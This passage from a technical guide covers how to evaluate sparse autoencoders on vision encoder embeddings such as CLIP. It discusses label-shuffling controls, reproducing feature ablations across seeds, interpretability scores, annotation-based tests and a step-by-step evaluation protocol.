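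Shuffling the labels tests whether information about the test images has leaked into the selection or training. If we shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of latents, accuracy on new images should be at chance, and a higher result means there is a leak. We still need the random dictionary as a control, because random latents may also separate the real classes, and shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this.

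An SAE should also be tested on images unlike those it was trained on, to measure how much accuracy the classifier loses when reconstructions replace the original embeddings. As an invented example, suppose that switching to drawings lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% with the original embeddings and from 78% to 60% with reconstructions. The loss from reconstruction has then grown from 2 percentage points to 10, so the SAE does not preserve what the classifier uses in drawings.

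### Repeating an edit with another seed

Different random seeds produce different dictionaries, and matching their atoms by direction doesn't settle whether they do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what happens when one deletes a latent in one SAE and its closest match in another. The experiments used patch vectors from DINOv2 and SigLIP. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the encoder's output on image $i$ after the deletion, and $\delta'_i$ is the change after deleting the match, the error is

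$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum_i\|\delta'_i-\delta_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$$

Li counted the edit as reproduced if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. This happened for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. It never happened when the second SAE had random atoms or when Li shuffled the matches. This test therefore separates trained dictionaries from random ones much more sharply than single-latent probes do.

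At the layer where the SAE sits, the same error depends on three quantities:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation strengths. Two atoms with $c=0.95$ look almost identical, but if $\rho=0.6$ and $r=1$, the error is 0.86 because the latents add nearly the same direction to different inputs. In an extreme check, Li kept every atom but shuffled the encoder rows among them. All matched atoms then had a cosine similarity of 1, but none of the edits carried over.

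The test takes less compute for a classifier on the final CLIP embedding because no later layers need to run. Deleting latent $j$ changes the centred class scores by $-z_j\tilde Wa_j$, and we can compare these vectors between seeds. Two atoms may then count as equivalent even if they differ in directions that don't affect the centred scores.

### Scores for interpretability

Many interpretability scores need neither labels nor a classifier. The monosemanticity score takes the images that activate a latent and calculates their average cosine similarity according to some reference encoder, with more weight on images that activate the latent strongly:

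$$\mathrm{MS}_j=\frac{\sum_{i<i'}z_{ij}z_{i'j}\,\cos(e_i,e_{i'})}{\sum_{i<i'}z_{ij}z_{i'j}}$$

where $e_i$ is the reference encoder's vector for image $i$. The result depends on that encoder's anisotropy, which is the tendency of its vectors to point in similar directions. A latent that fires on random images scores about as high as the average similarity of all images. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, this average is 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. The monosemanticity scores of the SAEs followed the same order, whichever encoder the SAE had been trained on.

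We can partly correct for this by subtracting the average similarity $s_{\text{all}}$ and dividing by the largest possible improvement, $1-s_{\text{all}}$. A score of 0.60 then becomes 0.57 with DINOv3 as the reference and 0.17 with CLIP. The paper's own remedy needs no reference encoder. It is the number of latents two images share divided by the number active in at least one of them, averaged over pairs of images that activate the latent being scored. If 24 latents are active across two images and 8 of these are active in both, the overlap is 0.33.

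The paper also tested whether either score predicts the effect of deleting latents. For each of 18 SAEs per encoder, it deleted the latents with the largest probe weights for a class and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. For CLIP, with four latents deleted, this drop had a correlation of 0.86 with the overlap score and 0.65 with the monosemanticity score. With 32 deleted, neither correlation was significant. For DINOv3, the monosemanticity score was the better predictor. The test did not measure damage to other classes, so it does not show that the deletions were selective. Both scores can be high for a latent that represents snow or a plain background, so neither measures whether an SAE preserves a given class.

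Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared seven metrics on 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and dataset. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, and the SAEs worked on patch vectors. One metric was an autointerpretability score, which they adapted from language models in these steps:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model caption every cell.
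2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the latent, and ask it what they have in common.
3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions of ten other images, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Most metrics did not correlate strongly with each other, and none correlated strongly with the autointerpretability score. Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and two of those had the opposite of the expected sign. For example, the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, came from an SAE with a standard ReLU on the vision transformer's patches of bird photos, but its autointerpretability score was only 0.16. The highest autointerpretability score, 0.43, came from a matching-pursuit SAE on DINOv2 with a monosemanticity score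 of 0.001.

This is good evidence against using one label-free score as a proxy for another, but the SAEs were unusual. About half the latents were active in the ReLU SAEs and a fifth in the TopK SAEs, so neither type was sparse in the usual sense. Pooling three very different types of SAE can also create or hide correlations that exist within one type. The evidence that the autointerpretability score matches human judgement is also weak. In a survey of 16 people about two latents, the model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

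Human labels give a more direct test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses the 312 annotated properties of the bird dataset CUB and the 80 object categories of COCO. For each property or category, the method picks the latent whose active images best match the labelled ones, removes the images it covers, and looks for another latent to cover the rest. It uses up to three latents, since one concept may be split across several, and scores the result with F1, which balances missed images against false alarms.

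Larger dictionaries score higher even without training, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE. On CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents. For CLIP, every type of SAE scored well below a linear probe on the original embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about the annotated properties that small groups of latents do not isolate.

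A latent can match the labels for the wrong reason. The images that most activated one latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but not all of them contained a ball. To detect such errors, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain or striped breast. They checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should:

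$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{added}}-\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which the edit switches a property's latents on, minus the share in which it switches them off. The dataset has 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs, and the COCO edits only removed objects. Klotz and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the bird edits that passed their automatic filter are faulty.

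This score fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching score also fell clearly. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Because untrained SAEs do about as well or better on these last two measures, a high score on either is not evidence of interpretability.

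The two label-based tests sometimes disagreed. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's vectors of birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 atoms, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes. On birds, the reconstruction error of two other SAE types rose with dictionary size, which the researchers interpret as overfitting, so their advice may not hold for SAEs trained on more data.

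### A protocol for CLIP embeddings

For an SAE on the final CLIP embedding, the tests fit together in this order:

1. Choose the labels, the test images and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before looking at any results. Measure the accuracy of a zero-shot head and a linear probe on the original embeddings. If neither can separate the classes, the labels cannot reveal whether the SAE lost anything.
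2. Train at least three SAEs with different seeds, one with frozen random atoms, and PCA and ICA baselines. Apply the same limit on active latents in training and testing.
3. Report L0, FVU and head-weighted error on held-out images, and the length of the average error, which reveals a constant offset.
4. Put the reconstructions into both heads, with and without rescaling to length 1. Report accuracy, agreement, KL divergence and the median margin, for all classes together and for those that matter most.
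5. Add a random error to each original embedding, with the same length as the SAE's error on that image, and repeat the substitution test. If the random errors do as much damage, the SAE is too inaccurate overall. If they do less, its errors are concentrated in directions the head uses.
6. Train a new probe on the reconstructions and compare it with the probe on the original embeddings.
7. Measure the sparse-probe curve and targeted probe perturbation, and compare them with the baselines and with shuffled labels.
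8. Repeat the substitution test and the new probe on shifted images, such as the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R.
9. Use annotations and edited images if the claim is that people can interpret the latents, and compare deletions across seeds if the claim is that CLIP itself has these features.

The SAE has missed the class information if, in every seed, the new probe in step 6 falls short of the original probe by more than the acceptable loss. The test set must be large enough to detect that loss. If, for 7% of images, reconstruction changes whether the classifier is right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.12 percentage points with 50,000 images, but 3.7 points with the 50 validation images that ImageNet has per class.

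Other combinations of results have different explanations:

| Original head on reconstructions | New probe on reconstructions | Few latents compared with random atoms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no loss | no loss | clearly better | class preserved, and a few latents represent it |
| no loss | no loss | no better | class preserved, but no small group of latents isolates it |
| loss | no loss | either | information preserved, but the old head cannot use it |
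| loss | loss | either | a miss that affects this head |
| no loss | loss | either | a miss of information that this head did not use |
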